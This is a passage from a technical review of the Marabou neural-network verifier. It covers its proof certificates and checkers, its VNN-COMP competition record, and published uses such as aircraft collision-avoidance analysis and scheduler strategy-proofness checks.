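In the 2022 paper, Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them and produced a certificate for each. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The native checker, a C++ program written for the purpose, accepted all but 77 of the leaves, or more than 99.99 percent.

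The failures affected 16 of the 113 queries. Most of these had only a few bad leaves, but one had many, perhaps because its equations contained very small coefficients. At a bad leaf, the stored vector fails to prove the answer, but the answer may still be correct. To check, Isac and colleagues passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, which took under 20 seconds on each and showed that all of them were UNSAT.

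Solvers like cvc5 are far too slow to verify a whole ACAS Xu network, but by the time Marabou reaches a leaf of its search tree, the splits and bounds have made the problem much easier. Isac and colleagues suggest applying this approach more generally, using a fast verifier for most of the problem and a precise solver for the few parts that cause numerical trouble.

Producing the certificates increased the running time by 5.7 percent on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. The researchers switched off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods for the experiments because those methods could not yet record proofs. The 5.7 percent probably does not include the time added by switching them off.

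Memory is a bigger problem. Marabou stores each lemma when it finds it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unneeded lemmas. When the solver finishes a leaf, the method works backwards from the proof vector to identify the bounds it uses, the lemmas that supplied them, and the earlier lemmas those depended on. It then tries to reduce this set of lemmas and deletes the rest during the run. In the example above, neither leaf uses the lemma about the second ReLU, so the method can delete it.

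The best version made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It added 7 to 20 percent to verification time.

### Checking the checker

The native checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved its code correct. A user who distrusts Marabou for these reasons might distrust the checker too, although it is a much smaller program.

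*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* addresses both concerns. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker, Imarabou, calculates with exact numbers. Because Imandra can prove theorems about the program it runs, the code that checks the certificates is the same code that the researchers proved correct. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), described a first version that read Marabou's proofs from JSON files, a common text format for data.

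Desmartin and colleagues proved that a valid vector rules out every solution, which is the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker needs. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover all possibilities and that all eight ReLU rules are correct. In the 2024 version, they had not yet combined these results into a proof that whenever Imarabou accepts a certificate, the query is UNSAT.

Imarabou is much slower than the native checker. In tests on 90 UNSAT queries about a small robot that has to navigate without a map, the native checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, and Imarabou took about 106 seconds, some 2,000 times as long. Exact arithmetic accounts for part of the difference, but Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of it to data structures they chose to make proofs easier. According to the PICID paper, Imarabou also does not support some basic optimisations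 that verifiers use, and this limits it to small networks.

### Proofs about a simplified network

Verifying a smaller network can also shorten proofs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose combining Marabou with CORA, a toolbox that can merge nodes with similar ranges. For each input, the merged network returns a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output. If no output in these ranges violates the property, neither does the original network.

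In one example, three hidden nodes have the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 0 and 0.09 to 0.11. Their weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA removes the three nodes and lets the output's bias vary within this range. Marabou can represent the variable bias with a pair of inequalities or an extra input.

The certificate then needs two proofs, one from Marabou that the smaller network satisfies the property and another that the merging was valid. A checker verifies the second by repeating the range calculation layer by layer. If Marabou finds a counterexample in the smaller network that does not work in the original, CORA makes the approximation more precise and Marabou tries again.

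Elboher and colleagues define the proof rules but leave the implementation and tests for later, so it is not yet clear how much shorter the proofs would be. Merging too many nodes would widen the ranges and probably produce more false counterexamples.

### PICID: learning from proofs

PICID, by the groups at the Hebrew University, Stanford and Amherst, uses certificates to speed up the search itself. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL tracks which ReLUs are active or inactive, while Marabou handles the linear constraints, tightens bounds and reports contradictions.

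When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID checks which case choices the proof depends on. Suppose the search has made ReLUs 3, 8, 12 and 20 active, but the proof vector uses only bounds that follow from the choices for 3 and 12. PICID then records a conflict clause stating that 3 and 12 cannot both be active, whether or not 8 and 20 are.

PICID uses the method for minimising proofs to find the relevant choices. It therefore leaves many irrelevant choices out of a clause, which the version of Marabou that reuses conflicts between queries does not do. A shorter clause rules out more of the search, and each clause comes with a proof that it is correct.

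In the small example, the active case gives the clause "the first ReLU is not active", and the inactive case gives "the first ReLU is not inactive". The two clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT. CaDiCaL carries out this last step and records it too.

PICID writes the whole proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An Alethe proof is a list of assumptions and steps, and each step gives its rule and the earlier lines it uses. Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic needs a coefficient for each bound as well as each equation, so PICID calculates the missing ones with exact arithmetic. Carcara, an independent program written in Rust, then checks the file. Nobody has formally verified Carcara either, but it uses exact arithmetic, has a much smaller codebase than PICID, and also checks proofs from other solvers. The prover Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs, which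 gives a stronger guarantee.

PICID uses Marabou's split-and-conquer mode to run on several processors. Each process writes its steps to a shared file, and at the end one process adds the steps that combine the results.

### How PICID performed

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces Alethe proofs without learning clauses. They used ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks from the verification competition. The table gives the number of UNSAT answers and, in brackets, the average solving time for the UNSAT queries that every method solved.

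| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID in parallel, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 (522 s) | 95 (226 s) | 110 (128 s) |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 (174 s) | 8 (64 s) | 10 (30 s) |
| SAFENLP | 1,080 | 202 (94 s) | 246 (19 s) | 263 (9 s) |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 165 (343 s) | 209 (75 s) | 215 (50 s) |

Clause learning made PICID 2.3 to 5 times as fast on these queries even without parallel solving. It helped less with finding counterexamples. On MNIST_FC, a set of digit classifiers, PICID found 25, compared with 36 for Marabou, though the parallel version found 54.

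Isac and colleagues report that PICID generated valid proofs in more than 99 percent of cases, but this leaves out answers without a completed check. Over the four benchmarks, the parallel version answered UNSAT 598 times:

| Result of the proof check | UNSAT answers |
|---|---|
| Carcara accepted the whole proof | 527 |
| Proof had holes, but the other steps were correct | 3 |
| Carcara rejected the proof | 2 |
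| Check ran out of time or memory | 12 |
| No proof, because preprocessing had already settled the query | 54 |

About 88 percent of the UNSAT answers had a fully checked proof. Parallel solving made the proofs slower to check, probably because the processes do not share clauses and may prove similar lemmas several times. On ACAS Xu, the average checking time rose from 503 to 1,014 seconds, although the parallel version solved more of the hard queries.

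A hole is a step that PICID leaves unproved. Before PICID writes a proof vector, it tests whether the vector gives a contradiction. If rounding errors prevent this, PICID marks the step as a hole for a more precise solver to handle.

On one CERSYVE query, PICID answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. Numerical instability probably caused the error. PICID's proof was one of those with holes, so anyone who checked it would have seen that it was incomplete and which parts of the search could contain the error. Carcara rejected the proofs for two other CERSYVE queries outright. Only PICID had solved these, so only the proof check could reveal a problem with them.

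The researchers also ran NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that produces proofs in its own format. It solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of them UNSAT, but its checker confirmed only 58 proofs. Carcara confirmed 94 of PICID's proofs without parallel solving and 98 with it. NeuralSAT's proofs leave out more detail, so its checker has to re-solve optimisation problems in floating-point arithmetic. A user who only needs answers would do better with NeuralSAT, but one who needs answers that someone else can check would get more of them from PICID.

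### What the certificates do not cover

Preprocessing is the largest gap. The certificate starts from the simplified query that preprocessing produces. If preprocessing wrongly removed a counterexample, every later step could be correct and Carcara would accept a proof of the wrong statement. The 54 answers without a proof depend entirely on preprocessing. Isac and colleagues plan to add proofs for this stage, which they say has also been difficult for other SMT solvers.

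A proof with holes is complete only once another solver fills them. The 77 bad leaves from 2022 all turned out to be harmless, but the CERSYVE error shows that users cannot assume bad leaves are always harmless.

PICID supports only ReLU. Its developers expect that adding other piecewise-linear functions will be straightforward, since each has a finite number of cases. Smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh are harder, because Marabou encloses them in approximations and would have to prove that each approximation is valid. PICID also doesn't directly support "or" in a property, so its developers had to divide each MNIST_FC query into nine.

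The same difficulty affects speed. The fastest verifiers rely on symbolic bounds such as those of DeepPoly/CROWN, which Marabou also uses by default when it does not have to produce proofs. PICID doesn't use them because they are hard to prove, and Isac and colleagues acknowledge that PICID cannot handle networks as large as the leading verifiers can. For now, a user who wants a certificate has to wait longer and may get no answer to a query that Marabou could solve without producing a proof.

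## How has Marabou done in the annual verification competition?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. Marabou came seventh in 2022, second in 2023 and third in 2024, and is not among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026. Its second place in 2023 depended on 200 answers about vision transformers, and those answers later proved unreliable. Its results on other networks were mixed. On several benchmarks with large networks, it found about as many counterexamples as the winner but proved far fewer properties.

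### How the scoring works

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines, and each team picks from types that cost about the same, roughly three dollars an hour in 2022. From 2022 to 2024 Marabou ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU). The 2023 winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on one with half as many processors and a GPU, which can calculate bounds for many nodes and many subproblems at once.

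Since 2023, tools have earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. In 2022 the penalty was 100 points, and the two fastest tools on each instance received small bonuses. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the results, so all benchmarks count equally, however many instances they contain. In 2023, a correct answer added about half a point to a tool's final score on a benchmark where the best tool solved 194 instances, and almost seven points on one where the best tool solved 15.

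A tool whose points on a benchmark are negative gets 0 for that benchmark, so wrong answers can lose it all its points there without reducing its score from other benchmarks.

Marabou also took part in 2021, when it was one of the four tools whose answers Elsaleh and Katz considered suspect. The organisers introduced standard file formats and hardware that year, and a fully automated evaluation in 2022. The results since then are:

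| Year | Place | Score | Instances solved | Version listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7th of 11 | – | – | 48a6f68 |
| 2023 | 2nd of 7 | 594.1 of 1,000 | 594, of which 200 are unreliable | 1a3ca60 |
| 2024 | 3rd of 8, later 4th | 751.0 of 1,200 | 1,394 | 1a3ca60, probably out of date |
| 2025 | not ranked | – | – | – |
| 2026 | not ranked | – | – | – |

The versions are the commits that the competition reports list.

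### From seventh to second

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists only five of the twelve scored benchmarks for Marabou. A tool gets no points for a benchmark it skips, so Marabou could have scored at most 500 of the 1,200 points. In 2023 it produced results on nine of the ten scored benchmarks.

The field of competitors had also changed. Four of the six tools that finished ahead of Marabou in 2022 did not return (MN-BaB, VeriNet, CGDTest and PeregriNN). The other two were α,β-CROWN, which won again, and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that, like Marabou, ran without a GPU. nnenum was therefore the only one of the six that Marabou overtook.

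On the six benchmarks that both Marabou and nnenum entered in 2023, nnenum scored 441.9 and Marabou about 365. Marabou made up the difference by handling more kinds of network, which earned it points on two benchmarks that nnenum did not enter. One has traffic-sign classifiers with the sign function, and the other, which Marabou's team proposed, has networks with sigmoids. On the sigmoid benchmark, Marabou solved 60 instances, compared with 72 for α,β-CROWN and 71 each for PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

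The rise probably did not come from a new search procedure, because the team described the same solving method in both years. The end of the speed bonus may have helped a little, since slower proofs now earned the same points as faster ones. In 2023, Marabou took about seven seconds on most of its ACAS Xu proofs, while nnenum usually needed less than one.

In the 2023 results of Brix and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 721 instances, Marabou 594, NeuralSAT 452 and PyRAT 416. Without the vision transformers, Marabou's total falls to 394, below both NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Removing them also affects Wu and colleagues' claim that Marabou scored the highest of all the CPU-based verifiers. Their table marks PyRAT as having GPU support, but in the competition it ran on the same type of machine as Marabou, without a GPU. Without the vision transformers, PyRAT leads Marabou by 585.5 points to 494.1, though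 Marabou still leads the tools that had no GPU support.

### Third place and 403 penalties

The 2024 competition had a regular track of twelve benchmarks, which at least half the teams had voted to include, and an extended track for the rest. Marabou entered all twelve regular benchmarks and came third with 751.0 points, behind α,β-CROWN with the maximum of 1,200 and PyRAT with 1,000.8. It scored no points in the extended track.

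This ranking was wrong because the scoring program had penalized NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in an unexpected format. When Brix and colleagues corrected the mistake, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second and Marabou dropped to fourth, though Marabou's score did not change.

Marabou received 403 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, more than any other tool. One was on ACAS Xu and the other 402 were on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when someone asks a chatbot if it is human. Each safeNLP network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, which should suit Marabou well.

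The published totals imply that Marabou reported at least 118 nonexistent violations on the safeNLP benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 queries without a penalty, 659 as SAT (the property is violated) and 421 as UNSAT (the property holds). Marabou correctly answered 375 of the SAT queries and 300 of the UNSAT ones, leaving 284 and 121. Its 402 penalties must fall among these remaining queries, so at least 118 were on UNSAT queries, where the only wrong answer is SAT. On the SAT queries that drew penalties, Marabou either wrongly reported that the property holds or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

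A mistake in reading the property could make a verifier report that the property holds when it doesn't, or the reverse. NeuralSAT received 35 penalties in 2023 because of such a mistake. If the same thing happened to Marabou, its solver may have correctly solved the wrong problem, but a user would still have received a wrong answer.

The penalties had a limited effect on Marabou's overall score because its safeNLP total of −53,550 points counted as 0. If those 402 queries had earned no points instead of penalties, Marabou would have scored 62.5 on the benchmark and 813.5 overall, still behind PyRAT.

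### Which version competed in 2024?

The same commit, 1a3ca60, is listed for both 2023 and 2024, and Wu and colleagues also identify it as the 2023 entry. If the 2024 listing is correct, Marabou competed that year with year-old code, and its result reflects none of the work done since.

That is probably wrong. The two competition versions behaved differently on the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues, and the 2024 one no longer supported vision transformers. Marabou also went from 5 to 13 proved properties on a benchmark of networks with two inputs, where α,β-CROWN proved 15 in both years, and fell from 34 to 24 on a benchmark of networks for databases and other computer systems.

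Other teams' entries also list commits that seem out of date. NeuralSAT's was the same in 2023 and 2024, although its team described several new features, and CORA's was the same in 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that Marabou's team reused the text of its 2023 entry without updating the commit. Different settings could explain some of the changed results, but are unlikely to explain all of them.

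The competition report does not reliably identify the code that ran in 2024. The listed commit is therefore a poor starting point for anyone trying to reproduce the result, and the result does not show how well version 2.0 performs.

### The competition since 2024

Marabou is not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues rank for 2025 or the thirteen that Ladner and colleagues rank for 2026. Haoze Wu helped to organise the competition in both years, but this would not have prevented him from entering. Other organisers had tools in the ranking, including Stanley Bak with nnenum and Taylor Johnson with NNV.

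It would now be harder for Marabou to rank high without a GPU. In the original 2024 ranking, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on machines without one. In 2026, the highest-ranked tool on such a machine came ninth.

The rules for counterexamples have also changed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted inputs, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer makes another tool's UNSAT answer wrong. Marabou's floating-point solver allows small errors in the bounds, so the team may have to adjust some counterexamples before submitting them.

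Every regular benchmark in 2026 also came in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which Marabou probably does not read yet. Tools could still use the older format, but the organisers want only the new one from 2027.

### Is Marabou "on par" with the leading verifiers?

Wu and colleagues write that Marabou is "on par with state-of-the-art verification tools," citing its second place in the 2023 competition. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they concede a "non-trivial performance gap" to GPU-based solvers such as α,β-CROWN, especially on larger networks, and mention plans to add GPU support.

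The benchmark results support the appendix. Each cell in the table gives Marabou's number first and α,β-CROWN's second.

| Benchmark | Year | Parameters per network | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2023 | 13,000 | 135 / 139 | 46 / 46 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 2023 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 35 / 35 | 27 / 27 |
| CORA team's image classifiers | 2024 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 / 24 | 134 / 134 |
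| Metaroom | 2024 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 46 / 91 | 7 / 7 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2024 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 0 / 117 | 30 / 32 |
| TinyImageNet images | 2024 | 3.6 million | 0 / 131 | 43 / 43 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 2023 | 500,000 to 68 million | 0 / 8 | 13 / 13 |
| VGGNet16 | 2023 | 138 million | 2 / 15 | 1 / 0 |

On these eight benchmarks, Marabou found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, even on networks with millions of parameters, but it proved fewer properties. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, α,β-CROWN proved 248 properties and Marabou proved none. Proving a property of a large network requires bounds that are both tight and quick to compute.

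Marabou found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on some benchmarks. On the 2023 traffic sign benchmark, it found 19, compared with 42 for α,β-CROWN. Across the 2024 regular track, it found 704, compared with 993, and nearly all of that difference came from the safeNLP benchmark.

The claim of parity therefore holds on some benchmarks, such as ACAS Xu and the aircraft parts, but not in general. Marabou did worse even on some small networks, solving only 62.5 percent of the safeNLP queries while α,β-CROWN solved them all. The claim also fails for proving properties of large networks, which many users want a verifier to do. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, since the range of permitted inputs and the number of undecided ReLUs also matter, but the difference in the number of proofs is too large for these factors to explain.

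### What the scores leave out

The competition's scoring favors verifiers that can handle many kinds of problems, but only problems that fit its format. Until 2026 each query could use only one network, with constraints on its inputs and outputs. Some teams changed their networks to get around this. One 2024 benchmark tests whether an aircraft controller's output stays close to a linear formula in its inputs. The format could not compare inputs with outputs, so the team added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer. In Marabou, a user could write this comparison directly as a linear constraint. Marabou can also constrain hidden nodes and combine several networks in one query, but it earned no points for either ability.

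The time limits were short, at 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu instance in 2023 and 20 seconds for a safeNLP instance in 2024. An engineer checking a controller before deployment may be willing to wait an hour or a night. Marabou's DeepSoI search did better against ERAN with longer limits, so the competition results may understate Marabou's value to such users. The 64 processors have the opposite effect, since few people run Marabou on a machine that large.

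Proof certificates did not count either, since an UNSAT answer earned 10 points with or without one. A tool that spent time on certificates also risked missing the time limit. The competition reports list a Gurobi licence for Marabou in all three years. If the team used Gurobi to solve the queries, as it did for the vision transformers, these scores came from a different program from the one that can produce certificates.

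## Who has used Marabou, and what did they find?

Most published uses of Marabou are research studies, and its developers took part in many of them. In the most detailed industrial study, researchers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing found unsafe behaviour in a collision-avoidance network that had already flown on a real aircraft. There is no documented case of a company using Marabou to develop or approve a product.

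### A network that had already flown

In 2023, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a network that steers an aircraft around another one and then back to its route. Cofer worked for Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, and Osipychev for Boeing's research division. The network had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. During the experiment, a monitor predicted both aircraft's paths and could switch to a plan from a backup program (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

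The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, which provides correct answers for comparison. This network instead learned by trial and error in simulated encounters, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and a reward for returning to the route. Because there was no table, the researchers had to work out what the network should do in each situation.

The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and one output. The inputs describe the intruder's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the aircraft's position relative to its route. The output sets the turn rate, between 3 degrees per second left and 3 degrees per second right.

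The network's output passes through a tanh function, which Marabou did not yet support. The researchers removed the function and converted their limits on the turn rate into limits on z, the value before the tanh. The turn rate is 3·tanh(z), so a right turn of at least 1.5 degrees per second means that z is at least 0.549. This conversion is exact because tanh always rises with z.

The other difficulty was that the inputs depend on one another. The distance from the route equals the distance from the starting point times the sine of an angle, but Marabou accepts only linear constraints on inputs. The researchers fixed the angle in each analysis to make the sine a constant, so each proof covers only the chosen angle.

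They first examined the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, to find out whether the network could let the distance shrink. If both fly at speed v, the distance changes at the rate

v · (cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − ω))

where β is the angle to the intruder, ψ is the intruder's relative heading and ω is the angle through which the aircraft turns in one second. When β − ψ and β − ω both lie between 0 and 180 degrees, the rate is negative exactly when ω is greater than ψ. This replaces the cosines with a simple comparison.

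Suppose the intruder is directly to the right and its heading points 1 degree further right. If the aircraft turns 2 degrees to the right, the two paths converge, and at 60 metres per second the distance shrinks by about 1 metre per second.

The aircraft can turn at most 3 degrees per second, so the researchers searched only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice matters. They found a violation at every intruder angle they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees. They suspect that the training simulations rarely reached such situations.

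These violations show that the network fails to maintain the distance its training was meant to enforce, but they are not near-collisions. The formula implies that the aircraft, which start 2,000 metres apart, approach each other at no more than about 7 metres per second in the range searched, and the network can still change course later.

The researchers also tested, at five arbitrary points, whether small input changes could reverse the direction of the advised turn. At one point, a change of 0.02 in the rescaled inputs was enough to switch the advice from a strong left to a right. An aircraft following such advice might swing back and forth.

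Finally, they described six encounters and what a sensible pilot would do in each:

| Encounter | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Head-on | turn |
| Intruder approaching from behind | turn |
| Side by side, same direction, close | do not fly towards the intruder |
| Side by side, opposite directions, dangerously close | do not fly towards the intruder |
| Intruder approaching from the right, dangerously close | turn left |
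| Intruder far away | stay on course, with no strong turns |

The network violated the expectation in five of the six cases. The exception was apparently the one in which the aircraft and the intruder flew side by side in the same direction, since Cofer reports that the aircraft then always turned away from an intruder closer than 2,750 metres.

Marabou found problems in a network that had been flight-tested, which is unsurprising because a flight test covers only a handful of encounters, while each query covers a whole range of them. The researchers blamed gaps in the training. They suggested that engineers could label each counterexample with the correct turn and train the network on it directly, or start new simulated encounters from it. They did not test either idea.

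The study shows that industrial engineers can use Marabou, but these engineers had help. They thanked Aleksandar Zeljić, one of Marabou's developers, and the DARPA contract that funded them had also paid for work on Marabou.

### Other company involvement

In 2020, researchers from Stanford and GE Global Research ran Marabou on a much larger set of queries. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks to imitate the table of an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a variant of ACAS Xu for small drones. Each network has five inputs and five hidden layers of 30 ReLUs.

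They wanted to know how widely the networks agree with the table. Each network had more than 810,000 training points, too many to check one by one. They therefore grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes, typically about 71,000 per network, and took a random sample of 36,375 boxes from 45 networks. (The other five networks always advise clear of conflict.)

If Marabou found a wrong advisory in a box, the program divided the box into four and checked each part, repeating this until the parts were 5 percent of the full range in each direction. This gave the percentage of the box in which the network is correct, which is more informative than a single SAT or UNSAT answer.

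The median network was correct in 99.66 percent of the volume tested, and 41 of the 45 exceeded 95 percent. The worst was correct in 67 percent. These figures probably overstate the networks' accuracy, because the boxes leave out the borders between advisories, where mistakes are most likely.

Marabou finished 36,277 of the boxes within 20 minutes each on four threads, with a median time of 3 seconds. Another 95 needed eight threads and a two-hour limit, and the last three needed 96 threads.

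Linear constraints were a problem here too, because the table describes the intruder's position by distance and angle, while the networks take two coordinates. A box in the table therefore becomes a region with curved edges. Irfan and colleagues replaced it with a slightly smaller region with straight edges, so every counterexample is real, but a proof does not cover the thin strips left out along the edges.

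They also analysed whole encounters, which is closer to what an aircraft operator needs to know, and this produced the study's strongest safety result. They divided the possible situations into 34.6 million cells and used ReluVal instead of Marabou because it was especially fast on small input regions. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same height, provided that the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. If either aircraft's turn rate can be off by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance drops to 475 feet, below the required 500 feet.

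Boeing has also worked with another verifier, Venus. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, a group from Imperial College London and Boeing that included Osipychev, used it to study two of Boeing's network-based systems. Cofer lists Marabou alongside α,β-CROWN, NNV and VeriNet as suitable tools. Collins also worked with the European aviation regulator on a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Marabou later handled the same problem as a competition benchmark, but this does not show that Collins used it in the project.

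Other companies have funded Marabou or employed co-authors of papers about it, but this does not show that they use it in their products. Some may do so privately, but aviation companies faced a practical obstacle because in 2023 the industry was still writing its guidance on certifying machine-learning systems.

### Can a user cheat the Decima scheduler?

Decima is a neural network that decides which job a shared computing cluster should run next. Users want their own jobs to finish early, so a good scheduler should be strategy-proof, meaning that no user can get a job scheduled earlier by misreporting what it needs. Otherwise, users will misreport their jobs' needs, and everyone may wait longer.

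*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether Decima has this property. Each job consists of stages, some of which need the results of others. Decima is a graph neural network, which means that it combines each stage's own data, such as the average task duration and the number of remaining tasks, with information passed along the connections between stages. It then scores every stage that is ready to run and chooses the one with the highest score.

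Suppose user A's job would run after user B's if A reported its needs truthfully. Marabou can check whether A's score could reach B's if A's reported duration varied within some range and all of B's data stayed fixed. A SAT result includes a false duration that would work, and UNSAT means that no false duration in the range would help A at that step.

A lie might also bring a benefit later, so the researchers considered sequences of decisions. Their program uses the solver to find which stages could come next, then which could follow each of those, and stops exploring a sequence once it can no longer lead to a violation. When a stage starts, only the part of the graph for that stage's job changes, so the program reuses the encoding of all the other jobs.

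The scheduler has more than 100 layers when written out as an ordinary network, while Wu and colleagues estimate that most verifiers target networks with fewer than 20. Errors in the bounds can grow with every layer, so the researchers developed the forward-backward analysis that Marabou 2.0 now includes. A forward pass calculates the values each node can take given the inputs, and a backward pass calculates the values it would need for the property to be violated. In their small example, the inputs limit one node to values between −0.1 and 1, but a violation would require −1.5 or less. The two ranges do not overlap, so the property holds and no case splits are needed.

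They also found a way to check several competing stages at once. Decima applies the same scoring network to every stage's internal values. Suppose three stages have values in the ranges −2 to 2, −1 to 3, and 3 to 5. The program first makes one query, instead of three, about an imaginary stage whose value can be anything from −2 to 5. If this stage cannot win, none of the three can. Otherwise, the program checks the third stage separately and the first two together, using the narrower range −2 to 3.

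The resulting tool is called vegas, and the later paper on Marabou 2.0 presents the work as an application of Marabou. Wu and colleagues report that strategy-proofness held for the vast majority of the job sets they examined. Decima's developers might need to change its training to remove the exceptions.

Because Marabou accepts constraints written by hand in Python, the researchers could check the original Decima design rather than a simplified copy. But each proof applies to one arrangement of jobs with a limited range of reported values, and the researchers assumed that no new jobs arrive. The proofs therefore do not establish that Decima is safe from manipulation in general.

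### Loops in a robot's behaviour

Guy Amir, Guy Katz and colleagues used Marabou to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation. A robot that keeps returning to the same state never reaches its target, even if it avoids every collision. Each output of the network may be acceptable on its own, so the query has to cover several steps.

For a loop of k steps, Wu and colleagues describe a query with k copies of the network. Linear constraints make the state after each decision the input for the next copy and require the final state to equal the initial one.

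A robot that turns 30 degrees at a time is stuck if its network chooses left when the robot faces some direction, and right when it faces 30 degrees further left. A query for this loop needs only two copies of the network. It requires "left" to be the highest-scoring output in the first copy and "right" to be the highest-scoring output in the second. If Marabou returns SAT, a robot that reaches either state will turn back and forth forever.

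Marabou could treat the copies as one long network and pass bounds through all of them. It could also divide the input ranges and search the parts in parallel, because the robot's network has few inputs. Marabou found loops in networks trained with leading methods, including cases where optimisation-based search programs found none. The researchers also observed such loops in a real robot, which confirms that they were not artefacts of the constraints.

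An UNSAT answer rules out only loops of the chosen length. To exclude longer loops, a user needs more copies of the network, and each copy adds a full set of ReLUs. Marabou is therefore better suited to exposing a faulty controller than to proving that a robot will always arrive.

### Quantised networks

Phones and other small devices often run quantised networks, whose integer arithmetic can change the answer. Suppose the scores of two classes are 0.34 and 0.26, and the device stores numbers in steps of 0.1. Both scores become 0.3, so the two classes tie. A proof about the original network may therefore not apply to the quantised one.

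Pei Huang, Haoze Wu and colleagues therefore described the integer arithmetic itself to Marabou. With steps of 0.1 and 8-bit integers, the stored value q of a number x is:

- r = Round(x / 0.1)
- q = Clip(r, −128, 127)

For x = 0.37, r and q are both 4, which represents 0.4. For x = 20, r is 200, but q is 127. Marabou has built-in constraints for both operations, so it could verify the quantised network directly.

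Rounding makes tight bounds especially valuable. A ReLU has two cases, but a rounded value has one for every whole number it can reach. If x / 0.1 can range from −128 to 127, there are 256 cases. If bound tightening narrows that range to between 2.2 and 4.4, only the cases 2, 3 and 4 remain.

### Explanations, smaller networks and repairs

Some programs call Marabou many times to answer questions that are not about safety. One use is to explain a decision by finding a set of input features whose values are enough to guarantee it. The program starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, then frees one feature at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the decision could change. If the result is UNSAT, the feature stays free, and if it is SAT, the program fixes the feature again.

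Suppose a network raises an alarm when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3, each input lies between 0 and 1, and the actual input is (1, 1, 0). If x₂ and x₃ are allowed to vary, the alarm still sounds, because 3x₁ alone reaches 3. If x₁ is allowed to vary as well, the sum could fall to 0, so the explanation is x₁ = 1. This result comes with a proof, whereas a common method such as LIME only estimates which features matter. The approach requires one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a digit. Researchers have applied it to images, text and robot navigation.

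Marabou can also help to shrink a network. Most pruning methods remove nodes that seem unimportant and then test the smaller network on samples. A verifier can take both the original and the smaller network in one query and check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen margin. Wu and colleagues cite two studies that used Marabou within a pruning algorithm to guarantee that the outputs stay within such a margin.

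Repairing a network reverses the usual roles of inputs and weights, because the input is a known example that the network gets wrong and the solver looks for new weights. Suppose the last layer computes 1·h₁ − 1·h₂, and the example gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 1 when it should be at least 2.5. If each weight may change by at most δ, the output can rise by 3δ, so the smallest sufficient δ is 0.5. Since h₁ and h₂ are known, the constraint is linear in the weights. Changing several layers at once is harder because it multiplies unknown weights together, though a later study by Idan Refaeli and Katz tackled this case. The repair is the smallest change that corrects the given examples, but the repaired network may make new mistakes on other inputs.

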